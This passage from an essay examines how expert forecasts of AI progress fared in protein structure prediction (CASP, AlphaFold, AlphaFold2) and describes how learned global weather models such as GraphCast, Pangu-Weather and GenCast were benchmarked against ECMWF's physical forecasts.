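For each contest, he took the average GDT_TS score that the best group achieved on the hardest targets, then calculated how much this average had risen per contest between 2012 and 2016. The runner-up in 2018, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly that amount. AlphaFold had improved by about 1.8 times as much, or "roughly two CASPs in one".

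He then extended the new, steeper line. If it continued, the average would reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years, and "perhaps" one could then call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. But he added that "we have no real reason to believe that it will", at least without new conceptual breakthroughs.

He had several reasons for caution:

- The usual rate of progress came from only the last few contests, and for about ten years before that the line had been nearly flat.
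- The difficulty of the targets varied from one contest to the next.
- New protein structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, so simply waiting for more data would not help.
- Part of the jump might be a one-off, because DeepMind could bring its engineering skill into the field for the first time only once.

He thought people might have left the conference "a bit too optimistic".

He also discussed goals other than a score of 85. Predictions were much further from a solution on a stricter version of the score, which counts only closer matches. Designing a drug to fit a protein requires an accuracy of about 1 Å around the place where the drug binds, and he was unsure whether the field had made "any detectable progress" on this. Another goal was to predict a structure from one sequence alone, without comparing it to related proteins. He saw no sign of real progress on that and wrote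 that it might be 20 years away. He thought explaining the whole folding process was even further off.

A peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), followed in May 2019. In it, AlQuraishi estimated that reaching 85 would take about five years, again assuming the trend continued, which moved the date from about 2022 to about 2024. The change probably means little, since the 2018 post also gives "~5 years" in a later passage. He was now more confident of at least some progress, because the best methods relied on related sequences and the number of known sequences was growing exponentially. He thought "new conceptual breakthroughs" were needed only for the harder task of predicting any structure from a single sequence.

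In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) repeated AlQuraishi's forecast without some of its hedging. He had offered four years as what might happen if things went well. The summary said it would take about four years "even if progress continues at the new pace", which made four years sound like the shortest wait one could expect. Because it closely follows his wording, it shouldn't count as a second opinion.

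### The contest organisers in 2019

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, including CASP's co-founder John Moult, gave the organisers' view in October 2019 in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. They wrote that for single protein chains the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting the overall shape, provided at least a few dozen related sequences were available.

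AlQuraishi had called the same problem unsolved ten months earlier, after the same contest. He thought predictors could do very well on perhaps 30% of proteins and reasonably well on another 20%. Much of the disagreement is about how high a score is needed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted a score above 50 as the correct overall shape, whereas AlQuraishi wanted 85.

They agreed with him about fine detail. Predictions were "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures" and from being good enough to design drugs with. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected further progress from deep learning in 2020 but did not say how much. They also wondered whether deep learning would help judge a model's accuracy, predict how proteins fit together, and refine roughly correct models by moving them closer to the real structure.

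In the three most recent contests, the best groups at refinement had improved only 60 to 70% of the models they received, and no single method had improved every one. Some of these groups relied mainly on molecular dynamics, the physical simulation of a protein's atoms. A cautious person might have concluded from these results that a program that got the overall shape right could still need many years, and better physics, to get the details right.

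### How AlQuraishi scored himself

AlphaFold2's results appeared on 30 November 2020, and some people on Twitter quoted an old post by AlQuraishi as proof that he had predicted them. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, replied that he "most certainly had not". He had expected the typical backbone error to fall to 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold2 reached 1.6 Å in 2020. He had expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and might have said that they were impossible without physics-based methods such as molecular dynamics.

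The table sets his expectations beside the scores that DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced. Two of the four come from memory.

| Goal | When he expected it | When he wrote this down | AlphaFold2 in November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of about 85 on the hardest targets | About 2022 to 2024, if the trend held | December 2018 and May 2019 | Median of 87.0 |
| Typical backbone error of 4 Å | 2022 | December 2020, looking back | 1.6 Å |
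| Scores above 90 for most targets | Late 2020s | December 2020, looking back | Median of 92.4 over all targets |
| Structure from a single sequence | Possibly 20 years away | December 2018 | Not reached; it still used related sequences |

His forecast was much further off for the details of protein structures than for their overall shape. The score he had hoped to see in four or five years came in two, and so did the accuracy he had expected to take about ten. His 2018 post had treated these as separate problems, but one program solved both at once.

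His estimate for the field as a whole held up better. He remarked that 4 Å by 2022 would have been "about right" judging by the next-best group in 2020. So he had judged the academic groups' pace fairly well but had not foreseen that a single laboratory would jump far ahead of them.

There is some reason to doubt the two recollections. AlQuraishi said he had never published the late-2020s date, and the 4 Å figure isn't in his 2018 post either. Even his summary of what he did publish had changed slightly. In 2018 he wrote of an average of about 85 if the trend held, but in 2020 he described this as a median "between 70 and 90" and left out the condition. However, both recollections make him look worse, and people rarely invent memories that do that. They also fit what he wrote in 2018 about how little progress he could see towards 1 Å.

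Shortly before the conference, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, but he didn't yet know the score. He guessed a median of about 80, which would already have meant that DeepMind had done in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4, so he had underestimated the result even though he knew it was remarkable.

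AlQuraishi explained his mistake by saying that forecasts of this kind are hard to make. In an engineering problem, he argued, competent people know what has to be done, and the question is whether they have the resources. Before AlphaFold2, nobody knew how to predict structures accurately, so the work might have taken a year, a decade or a century. He had thought he had "a pretty good handle on the problem", but structure prediction turned out to be easier than he and others had believed. If he was right that such forecasts are hard, he should have given a very wide range around his four-year estimate in 2018, but he did not.

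### Surprise remembered afterwards

Most of the quotations now used to show how unexpected AlphaFold2 was date from after the result. Freethink's *DeepMind AI cracks the code of protein structures* reports that Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute told a press conference she had been "beginning to think" nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". In the same announcement, Moult recalled "wondering if we'd ever get there".

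These experts know the field well and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but their remarks are weaker evidence than a forecast from 2018. People who know an outcome find it hard to recall what they expected beforehand, and the occasion invited expressions of surprise. DeepMind also chose which comments to print, and would not have included an expert who was unimpressed. None of the three said what they had meant by "solved" or when they had held the belief. Moult may be remembering doubts from the long period without progress, since thirteen months before the announcement he had published a paper that described one part of the problem as essentially solved.

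Ramakrishnan's "decades" is also hard to reconcile with what people in the field had published. AlQuraishi's longest estimate for accurate structures was about ten years, even including estimates he recalled from memory. His 20-year figure was for prediction from a single sequence, which AlphaFold2 did not attempt. Many scientists may privately have been more pessimistic than AlQuraishi, especially those who did not work on prediction, but it is harder to establish when they held those opinions.

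A doctoral student at Oxford left a more useful recollection in Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*. Like the others, the student wrote that nobody had expected a solution so quickly. But the student had also chosen structure prediction as a PhD topic, assuming the field needed several more years of work along many lines, and now wondered whether to change topics. A PhD topic is a serious commitment, and the student made it before the result, so the choice suggests that the student really did expect the problem to take "several years", which is close to AlQuraishi's published forecast and far short of decades.

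### Why this was a different doubt from the one about weather

In 2020 weather sceptics were asking whether a neural network could compete with the best physical model at all, a question protein scientists had settled for their own field in 2018. AlQuraishi recalled that even before the 2018 results came out, some of his colleagues expected a neural network other than AlphaFold to win, built by Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago. Xu described the first AlphaFold as broadly similar to what other teams were doing with AI, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The rest of the field also improved in 2018, which AlQuraishi attributed largely to the spread of deep learning.

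The open questions about proteins were therefore how fast learned methods would improve and how accurate they would become. Physics was relevant to accuracy. The first AlphaFold found its structures by minimising a learned function combined with conventional physics-based energy terms. In his 2019 letter, AlQuraishi wrote that physics-based programs were still the main approach for proteins with few known relatives, and he expected networks to do better as their builders added more physics and chemistry. Unlike Palmer on weather, nobody in this group defended physical simulation as the better overall method.

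CASP gave protein scientists a common score and a trend line, so they could put dates on their predictions, while weather scientists had no shared benchmark for learned models until 2020. But CASP produced new results only every two years, and in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* AlQuraishi complained that research groups guarded their discoveries between contests. Anyone following his trend line after December 2018 had to wait almost two years for the next point, which was AlphaFold2's result.

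## Benchmark tests of learned weather models, 2020 to 2024

By early 2020 a few groups had built learned global forecasts, but it was hard to tell whose was best because each group had chosen its own data and comparisons. In February Rasp and colleagues, including Dueben and Weyn, published WeatherBench so that everyone could work on the same problem. The best learned forecasts at the time were about as good as a physical model run on a grid of 200 to 300 kilometres. By the end of 2022, several had scored close to or better than ECMWF's operational forecast.

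### WeatherBench and its baselines

WeatherBench is a simplified copy of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, covering 1979 to 2018. ERA5's maps have 721 by 1,440 points, and one variable at one height takes up almost 700 gigabytes, more than most researchers could use to train a neural network. Rasp and colleagues put the data on coarser grids, the coarsest with 32 by 64 points, about 600 kilometres apart at the equator. Entrants can train on any years up to 2016, and the test years are 2017 and 2018. All forecasts are scored on the coarsest grid. Rasp and colleagues found that scoring some of the forecasts on finer grids changed the scores by less than 1%.

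The two main targets are Z500 and the temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 kilometres up), forecast three and five days ahead. The atmosphere is still fairly predictable at that range, but storms have time to form and move, so a network can't succeed just by shifting today's weather map along. The main score is RMSE. Rasp and colleagues left out extreme weather, which has no standard definition and is too rare to affect an average error much. They also left out probability forecasts, but they called both important and encouraged users to test them separately.

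The baselines included linear regression, the simplest way of learning from the data, which was about as accurate at five days as the average for the week of the year. A small neural network did slightly better when it predicted five days ahead in a single step. When it moved forward in six-hour steps, its errors grew quickly after about a day and a half, and by day five they were nearly twice those of the weekly average.

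To make the comparison fairer, Rasp and colleagues also ran the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, on two very coarse grids, with spacings of about 310 and 210 kilometres. These runs used roughly as much computing as a learned model might, and the team thought beating them "should be a realistic target".

### Level with a coarse physical model

Within six months, two learned models had reached that target or come near it. Weyn and colleagues presented one, a cube-shaped network, in March 2020. Rasp and Thuerey (2020) presented the other that August in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, which appeared in a journal the following year. The table gives typical Z500 errors, converted into metres of height.

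| Forecast | Grid spacing | Error at 3 days (m) | Error at 5 days (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the week of the year | | 83 | 83 |
| WeatherBench's small network | 5.6° | 64 | 77 |
| IFS, coarsest run | 2.8° | 50 | 76 |
| Weyn and colleagues | 1.9° | 38 | 62 |
| Rasp and Thuerey | 5.6° | 27 | 51 |
| IFS, second coarse run | 1.9° | 27 | 47 |
| Operational IFS | 0.1° | 16 | 34 |

Rasp and Thuerey's two figures come from different networks. One kind of network was trained for a single lead time, such as three days, and was best up to about that point. The other received the lead time as an input and could forecast any time up to five days ahead. Both produced each forecast in a single step. When Rasp and Thuerey fed their network its own output, the errors compounded. Weyn and colleagues had solved a harder problem in this respect, since their model could run indefinitely.

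To get more training examples, Rasp and Thuerey trained their networks first on 150 years of weather simulated by a physics-based climate model, then on ERA5. This cut the three-day error from 32 to 27 metres. Networks trained only on simulated weather predicted real weather almost as well as those trained only on ERA5.

The comparison favors the networks somewhat because the coarse IFS runs were weak baselines, as Weyn and colleagues had warned. The finer of the two runs also started from conditions slightly different from the ERA5 maps used for scoring, so it began with a small error. The operational IFS was still far more accurate, with a smaller error at five days than Weyn and colleagues' network had at three.

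Rasp and Thuerey wrote that a purely data-driven approach was unlikely to close this gap "because not enough training data exists", and referred readers to Palmer's essay for the theoretical argument. When they made their network larger, its forecasts improved by less and less, while the difference between its errors on training data and on test data grew. They inferred that a given amount of data probably sets a limit on skill. Finer grids did help, but they expected these to need larger networks, which would need still more data. Theirs was one of the better-founded doubts of the period, since they had just built the best learned model on the benchmark.

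### How the 2022 models work

Four models changed the field in 2022: Ryan Keisler's graph network and FourCastNet in February, Pangu-Weather in November and GraphCast in December. All four learn to turn a map of the atmosphere into one for a slightly later time, and repeat this step to make longer forecasts. GraphCast, built at DeepMind and Google (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), is a good example to examine in detail.

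1. **Take in two states of the atmosphere.** One is for the present and one for six hours earlier, so the network can see how things are changing. Each state has 1,038,240 grid points about 25 kilometres apart, with 227 values at each point: five quantities near the surface, and six others (such as wind, temperature and humidity) at 37 heights. That makes about 236 million numbers.
2. **Move the information onto a mesh.** A latitude-longitude grid crowds its points together near the poles. GraphCast's mesh starts from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. Splitting every triangle into four, six times over, gives 40,962 nearly evenly spaced nodes. The mesh also keeps the links from all the earlier, coarser versions, so some nodes have direct connections to others thousands of kilometres away.
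3. **Pass messages between the nodes.** Each node holds a list of numbers describing its surroundings. In each round, a small neural network computes a message along every link from the numbers at its two ends, and each node then updates its list using the messages it has received. GraphCast does this 16 times. The long links carry information across an ocean in a few rounds, and the short ones handle local detail.
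4. **Return to the original grid.** The last part of the network converts the nodes' numbers into a predicted change at every grid point, and adds it to the present state.
5. **Repeat.** The new state and the present one become the next pair of inputs. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

If X_t is the state now, X_{t−1} the state six hours ago, and hats mark predictions, the first two steps are

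X̂_{t+1} = GraphCast(X_t, X_{t−1})

X̂_{t+2} = GraphCast(X̂_{t+1}, X_t)

and from the third step on, both inputs are predictions.

Lam and colleagues trained the network on 39 years of ERA5. The training program ran it forward for up to 12 steps, or three days, and adjusted its 36.7 million weights to reduce

L = average of s_j w_j a_i (x̂ − x)²

where x̂ and x are the predicted and true values of variable j at grid point i, and the average covers dates, steps, places and variables. The factor a_i weights each grid box by its area, as in RMSE. The factor s_j puts the variables on a common scale by dividing by how much each normally changes in one step, and w_j lets the designers emphasise some variables over others. Nothing in this formula requires the network to conserve mass or energy. The only penalty is for differing from ERA5.

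A finished network makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine-learning chip.

Six-hour steps, training over several steps and graph networks were familiar by 2020. The 2022 models used them with far more detailed data.

### Four models in ten months

Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, described the first of them. The model used a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator) and followed six variables at 13 heights. Keisler estimated that it carried 50 to 2,000 times as much information from step to step as the 2020 models. It had only 6.7 million weights, and training took five and a half days on one graphics processor and cost about $370.

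Keisler saw no sign of overfitting, the problem that had worried Rasp and Thuerey. Their explanation of it may account for the difference. Similar weather maps can lead to many different outcomes five days later, so a network needs a lot of examples to learn the average outcome. Over six hours the outcome is almost fixed, so the network learns more from each example. Nobody tested this directly, and Keisler wrote that the project had prioritized making good forecasts over finding out exactly why they were good.

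Because ERA5 uses twelve-hour windows, a map used to start a forecast can contain information from up to twelve hours later. To correct roughly for this when comparing the learned model with operational forecasts, Keisler matched its 24-hour forecasts with the physical models' 18-hour ones, and kept the same six-hour offset at other lead times. For 2020, outside the tropics, the learned model was generally better than the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main global model of the United States, and generally somewhat worse than ECMWF's. The scoring used a coarse grid, which is standard practice but ignores the finer detail that the physical models provide. The learned model's forecasts became smoother with time, and beyond about six days a hexagonal pattern from the mesh began to appear in them.

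*FourCastNet* (2022) followed within days, written by Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, mostly from the chip company NVIDIA and American universities and laboratories. It described the first learned global model to work at the full detail of ERA5's grid, about 30 kilometres. The network cuts the map into small patches and mixes information between them by breaking the whole pattern into waves of different lengths, which takes much less computing than comparing every patch with every other. It tracks 20 variables and produces a week's forecast in less than two seconds.

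Pathak and colleagues reported that FourCastNet was comparable to the IFS up to about three days and then lagged "close behind" it for the rest of the week. For Z500, however, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, put FourCastNet's five-day error at the equivalent of 49 metres, against 34 for the IFS. Rasp and Thuerey's error in 2020 was only slightly higher, at 51 metres, on a far coarser grid. Finer detail alone did not bring a learned model level with the IFS on the broad pattern of highs and lows. It did improve forecasts of things that no coarse grid can show properly, such as surface winds and rain, and Pathak and colleagues reported better scores than the IFS for rain.

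Bi and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Huawei, blamed two features of the earlier models. Most of them treated the atmosphere as a stack of separate flat maps, so Pangu-Weather treats height as a third dimension. Error also built up over repeated short steps, since a model that takes six-hour steps needs 28 of them to forecast a week ahead and each adds some error. They therefore trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always used the fewest steps possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps of 24 hours, and a 23-hour forecast takes three of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1. The networks have about 256 million weights in total. Each took 16 days to train on 192 graphics processors and was still improving when the computing budget ran out.

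In tests on 2018 data, Pangu-Weather's five-day Z500 error was 30 metres, 11% below that of the IFS. Bi and colleagues reported lower errors than the IFS for every variable they compared, at every lead time from one hour to a week. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were typically as accurate as IFS forecasts with lead times at least 12 hours shorter. Bi and colleagues declared that these results ended the debate over whether learned methods could surpass numerical weather prediction.

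Bi and colleagues' comparison of Pangu-Weather with the IFS was not quite as strong as that. Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 and the forecasts were also scored against ERA5, whereas the IFS started from ECMWF's operational analysis. The IFS forecasts came from a public archive of coarser output. Bi and colleagues used HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, only to compare the tracks of tropical cyclones.

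Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast mainly with HRES. They used a large scorecard of variables, heights and forecast ranges, as ECMWF does when deciding whether a new version of its model is an improvement. To be fair to HRES, they scored it against its own analyses rather than against ERA5, and they matched how far ahead the observations used for each starting state extended. In the first version of the paper, from December 2022, GraphCast had the lower error on 90.0% of 2,760 combinations in 2018. In a later revision, the figure was 90.3% of 1,380 targets. GraphCast also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Bi and colleagues had reported.

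The revised paper tested GraphCast on some kinds of dangerous weather that it had not been specifically trained to predict. For atmospheric rivers, the narrow streams of moist air that bring heavy rain to places such as the west coast of North America, GraphCast's errors were 25% lower than HRES's at short range and 10% lower at longer range. GraphCast was better at identifying unusually hot conditions 5 and 10 days ahead, but HRES was better 12 hours ahead.

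Lam and colleagues also checked whether such a model goes out of date. They trained versions on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 and tested them all on data from 2021. The version trained only through 2017 was still competitive with HRES, and training on more recent years improved the forecasts.

### How long it took

Keisler's model appeared in February 2022, a year after Schultz and colleagues' review. It was the first learned model that could reasonably be called competitive, because it generally beat one leading weather service's model and came close to another's.

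The first model to do better on most targets came after 21 or 22 months, depending on how strict a test is required. Pangu-Weather, at 21 months, did better on everything its builders measured, but with the advantages described above. GraphCast, at 22 months, was tested under more careful rules and beat the forecast that most people regarded as the world's best. Counting from Rasp and Thuerey's August 2020 paper, Keisler's model came after 18 months and the first model to do better on most targets came after 27 or 28.

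Bi and colleagues quoted the review's phrase about fundamental breakthroughs and said the breakthrough had come "much earlier than they thought". Like Olivetti and Messori later, they took the phrase to refer to beating numerical weather prediction rather than replacing the whole chain from observations to forecasts, which none of the four models attempted. So the 12 and 22 months show how quickly the field moved after the review, but not how wrong the review was.

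### ECMWF's own test of Pangu-Weather

Huawei made Pangu-Weather public, so ECMWF could run it on its own computers. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) reported the results. All 17 authors, including Dueben, worked at ECMWF. Unlike in the earlier tests, they started Pangu-Weather from the same operational analysis as the IFS, as a weather service would have to, and compared some of its forecasts with thermometer readings from European weather stations as well as with analyses. The main test periods were the summer of 2022 and the following winter, which were not in the model's training data.

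In winter, Pangu-Weather forecast Z500 and 850 hPa temperature as well as the operational IFS beyond about three days. At two days its Z500 errors were larger, mostly because of an error that developed quickly over the central Arctic. Results for station temperatures were similar. Chantry and colleagues summed up the finding in June 2023 by calling the model "a legitimate rival for the IFS".

A tie is a weaker result than Bi and colleagues had claimed, and the change of test probably explains part of the difference. The new test compared Pangu-Weather with the full nine-kilometre forecast from a newer version of the IFS than the one in use in 2018, and it no longer used ERA5 both to start the network's forecasts and to score them. But starting from the operational analysis improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts for about the first four days, even though the network had never trained on it, because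 that analysis is more accurate than ERA5.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also ran the IFS on a 28-kilometre grid, about the same as Pangu-Weather's. At day six, this version's Z500 errors were only slightly larger than those of the nine-kilometre version. Using ERA5's coarser grid therefore puts a learned model at little disadvantage in Z500 at longer ranges, but at a greater disadvantage in temperature at day two.

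The learned model's systematic error grew almost in proportion to the length of the forecast, while that of the IFS levelled off. Statistical correction of the output can remove much of this kind of error.

The two models also tended to fail on the same days. Over the winter, the daily errors in their six-day forecasts for Europe had a correlation of 0.54, and both models forecast the weather of 6 February 2023 badly. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues concluded that the two are about equally sensitive to chaos. A learned model therefore needs an ensemble of forecasts as much as a physical model does.

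Their evaluation did not cover rain, because Pangu-Weather doesn't predict it.

### What a low RMSE can hide

RMSE rewards smooth forecasts, and a short calculation gives the size of the reward. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, the height of a pressure surface at some place in five days' time has a range of possible values, with mean μ and variance σ². The expected squared error of a forecast f is

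E[(f − x)²] = (f − μ)² + σ²

which is smallest when f = μ. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the average of all the possible outcomes. A physical model computes one possible outcome. Even if it were perfect, so that its forecast was a random draw from the right range, its expected squared error would be 2σ², twice as large. Its RMSE would be about 41% higher than that of the average.

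For example, suppose a storm has an equal chance of lowering the pressure surface by 100 metres at a certain place or missing it entirely. Predicting either outcome gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. Predicting a 50-metre dip gives 2,500 every time. The 50-metre forecast scores better even though that dip will not happen, and anyone who relied on it would prepare for a moderate storm that will not occur.

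Smoothing could in principle more than account for Pangu-Weather's 11% advantage over the IFS at five days. A lower RMSE does not, on its own, show that a learned model's forecasts contain more information about the coming weather.

ECMWF can also produce a smooth forecast by averaging the members of its ensemble. In Ben Bouallègue and colleagues' tests, this average had the lowest RMSE, ahead of Pangu-Weather and the IFS. It also scores well in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), an update of the benchmark by Google and ECMWF staff that covers forecasts up to 14 days and uses the scoring practices of the leading weather centres. However, the ensemble average does not look like a real weather map, because averaging removes the features on which the members disagree.

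The smoothing was severe in some models and mild in others. A sample five-day rain forecast from Rasp and Thuerey's network contained no extreme rain. Pangu-Weather's maps lacked fine detail, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that its highs and lows departed from normal about as much as those of the IFS, and that this hardly changed as the forecast went on. One likely reason is that its training penalised errors over a single step of at most 24 hours, when there is little uncertainty to average over. GraphCast's training covered three days, which encourages more blurring. Weyn and colleagues had seen hints of the same effect in 2020 when they trained over more steps.

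Lam and colleagues acknowledged that GraphCast expresses uncertainty by blurring its forecasts. To measure how much this helped, they blurred the forecasts of both GraphCast and HRES by the amount that would minimise the error, then compared them again. GraphCast still had lower error on 88.0% of the targets, down from 90.3%. Blurring therefore accounts for little of its advantage on this count, though the test did not measure whether the forecasts contain enough detail to be useful.

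Tropical cyclones show the practical drawback most clearly. For 2018, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather placed cyclones about as accurately as the IFS but made them too weak, with too little wind and too high a pressure at the centre. It also missed more of them. Its five-day forecasts included 61 of the 107 recorded storms, compared with 86 for the IFS. Nearly all of the difference was in the weaker storms. Among those that reached hurricane strength, the IFS had 34 and Pangu-Weather had 33. Chantry and colleagues described the same pattern in Cyclone Freddy in 2023, where Pangu-Weather placed the centre correctly but underestimated the wind.

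Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone intensity less accurately than the operational IFS partly because it was trained on ERA5, whose 31-kilometre grid is too coarse to represent the core of a strong cyclone at full strength. ECMWF's forecasts from ERA5, which use a physical model on a similar grid, were also less accurate than the operational IFS on intensity. But they were more accurate than Pangu-Weather's, so the coarse grid can't be the whole explanation.

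Learned models did reasonably well on some kinds of extreme. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested how well each model could predict, six days ahead, whether the temperature at a station would be among the highest of the summer. After removing each model's systematic error, they found Pangu-Weather somewhat better than the IFS, significantly so for roughly the hottest quarter to tenth of the readings. The two were about equal at predicting cold spells in winter. However, these events are fairly common, and a heatwave covers a large area, so smoothing harms heatwave forecasts less than cyclone forecasts.

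### From one forecast to many

Chantry and colleagues argued that weak extremes came from the training goal rather than from a basic defect of machine learning. They suggested generative models, which learn to produce realistic examples rather than averages. Ilan Price and colleagues published one such model, Google DeepMind's GenCast, in *Nature* in December 2024. It begins each step with random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, until a plausible map for 12 hours later remains. Different noise gives a different plausible future, and many such runs make an ensemble.

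The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members x_i and an outcome y it is

CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ × average of |x_i − x_j|

and lower is better. The first part measures how far the members are from what happened. The second gives credit for disagreement among them, so that an ensemble does best when its spread matches the real uncertainty. With a single forecast the second part is zero and the score is just the size of the error.

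In the storm example, an ensemble in which every member predicts a 50-metre dip scores 50. One in which half the members predict 100 metres and half predict nothing scores 50 − 25 = 25, which is better. A learned model therefore cannot win on this score by blurring its forecasts, although it could on RMSE.

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's 50-member ensemble on weather from 2019, at ranges of up to 15 days. GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets and predicted tropical cyclone tracks more accurately. Of the tests up to 2024, this one most directly addresses Palmer's doubt about days 7 to 10, which was mainly about reliable probabilities. GenCast still relied on ERA5 for its training data and starting states.

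## The blind protein prediction contests of 2016 to 2020

Entrants in CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, submit their predictions before anyone has published the answers. Readers therefore need to take less on trust than they did with the learned weather models, which were tested on past years whose weather was already public and could have been tuned to those years. After a long standstill, CASP results first improved in 2016, improved more in 2018 and leapt in 2020.

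### How CASP guards against false progress

A group can enter up to five models for each target, but it must say in advance which it thinks is best. Assessors give most weight to that one, so a group gains little by covering several possibilities. The assessors learn the groups' names only after presenting their conclusions, according to Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) in their report on the 2016 contest, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII*.

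An easy set of targets could still look like progress, so the organisers rate each target's difficulty by how closely its sequence and structure resemble those of proteins already in the PDB. By this measure, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in difficulty among the template-free targets of 2014, 2016 and 2018. AlQuraishi, who had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year, reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the organisers rated its targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

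CASP's trend lines use the best model that any group entered for each target, which nobody can identify until the answers are known. In 2018 the first AlphaFold supplied the best model for only about a third of targets, so a biologist who relied on it alone would have done worse than the trend line suggests. In 2020 nearly all the best models came from one program, so this weakness hardly mattered.

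### From a standstill to deep networks

For roughly ten years before 2012, scores on targets without known relatives barely changed. Predictions of which amino acids touch each other had stalled too. Assessors score these predictions only on pairs at least 24 places apart in the sequence, and they count a pair as touching if certain atoms in the two amino acids lie within 8 Å of each other. They check a group's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids in the chain, or 30 for a chain of 150. From 2000 to 2014, typically about six of those 30 would have been right.

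In 2016 the best group's precision rose from 27% to 47%, or about 14 out of 30. The main cause was the statistical method that fits all pairs of positions at once, which most groups had now adopted. The method also clearly improved the predicted structures. Half of the 32 template-free targets with more than 100 amino acids got a model scoring above 50 on GDT_TS, enough for a correct overall shape, which had almost never happened before for such long chains. But the method needed at least several hundred related sequences. One target with 5,095 got a model scoring 80, while the automatic servers averaged 39.

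The table takes its hard-target scores for 2016 and 2018 from Lupas and colleagues, and its figures for contacts and for 2020 from the organisers.

| Contest | Precision of predicted contacts | Best models' GDT_TS on hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | About 40 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | Over 60 |
| CASP14 (2020) | No further improvement | About 85 at the hardest end |

The rise in 2018 came from deep neural networks. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates their first appearance at CASP to 2012, but AlQuraishi credits Jinbo Xu's group with showing the networks' first real impact on structure prediction, in 2016.

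Xu's method treats contact prediction like image recognition. The image is an L-by-L table of all the pairs in a chain of L amino acids. The network estimates whether each pair touches, using inputs that include how strongly the two positions have changed together in related proteins. It slides small filters across the table, so each estimate takes account of neighbouring pairs, and stacking many layers spreads information across the whole table. Each layer of this "residual network" adds a correction to its input, which makes very deep stacks easier to train.

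The surroundings help because real contacts form patterns. For instance, two side-by-side strands produce a diagonal line of contacts, so a gap in the line is probably a missed contact. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned such patterns, though nobody had published an analysis. The networks also handled proteins with few known relatives better.

Several groups used such networks in 2018. Hou and colleagues, who came third, credited their ranking mainly to deep learning and the prediction of contacts and distances. Shortly before the results came out, Xu published a version that predicted the distance between two amino acids, rather than only whether they touched. It kept the most likely distance for each pair and passed these distances to a standard program that built the structure.

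### The first AlphaFold

DeepMind's 2018 program also predicted distances, apparently without knowing of Xu's work, but it kept the whole range of possibilities. For each pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability to every distance band, and the program turned these probabilities into a function to minimise:

V = −Σ [ ln P_ij(d_ij) − ln P_ref(d_ij) ]

The sum runs over all pairs, d_ij is the distance between amino acids i and j in a trial structure, and P_ij is the network's probability for that distance. P_ref is a learned estimate of how common the distance is in general, included so that a pair doesn't lower V just because its distance is common. Leaving P_ref aside, a distance with a predicted probability of 60% adds 0.5 to V, and one with a probability of 5% adds 3.0. A structure with a low V therefore agrees with as many of the confident predictions as possible.

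The program added terms for the predicted backbone angles, plus a conventional physics-based energy. It then took a trial shape and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that lowered the total. According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, DeepMind began with more complicated methods, including one that assembled fragments, and found halfway through the contest that this simpler method worked just as well.

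CASP ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations each one scores above the average on each target. On the template-free targets, *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives the first AlphaFold 52.8 against 36.6 for the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group. Zhang's group still predicted only contacts but had a much more elaborate program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi guessed that, without DeepMind, academics would have combined Xu's distance predictions with Zhang's folding program and reached a similar level by 2020, which would put DeepMind about one contest ahead of everyone else.

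### How AlphaFold2 works

DeepMind almost completely replaced the program for the 2020 contest. AlQuraishi criticised the company for giving few details at the conference, but *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the full method the following July.

Earlier programs reduced the aligned sequences of related proteins to summary statistics for each pair of positions before passing them to the network. AlphaFold2 keeps the sequences themselves. It works with two tables. The first has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain, and the second has an entry for each pair of positions. Each entry is a list of numbers that the network repeatedly revises. AlphaFold2 can also use the known structures of related proteins as templates.

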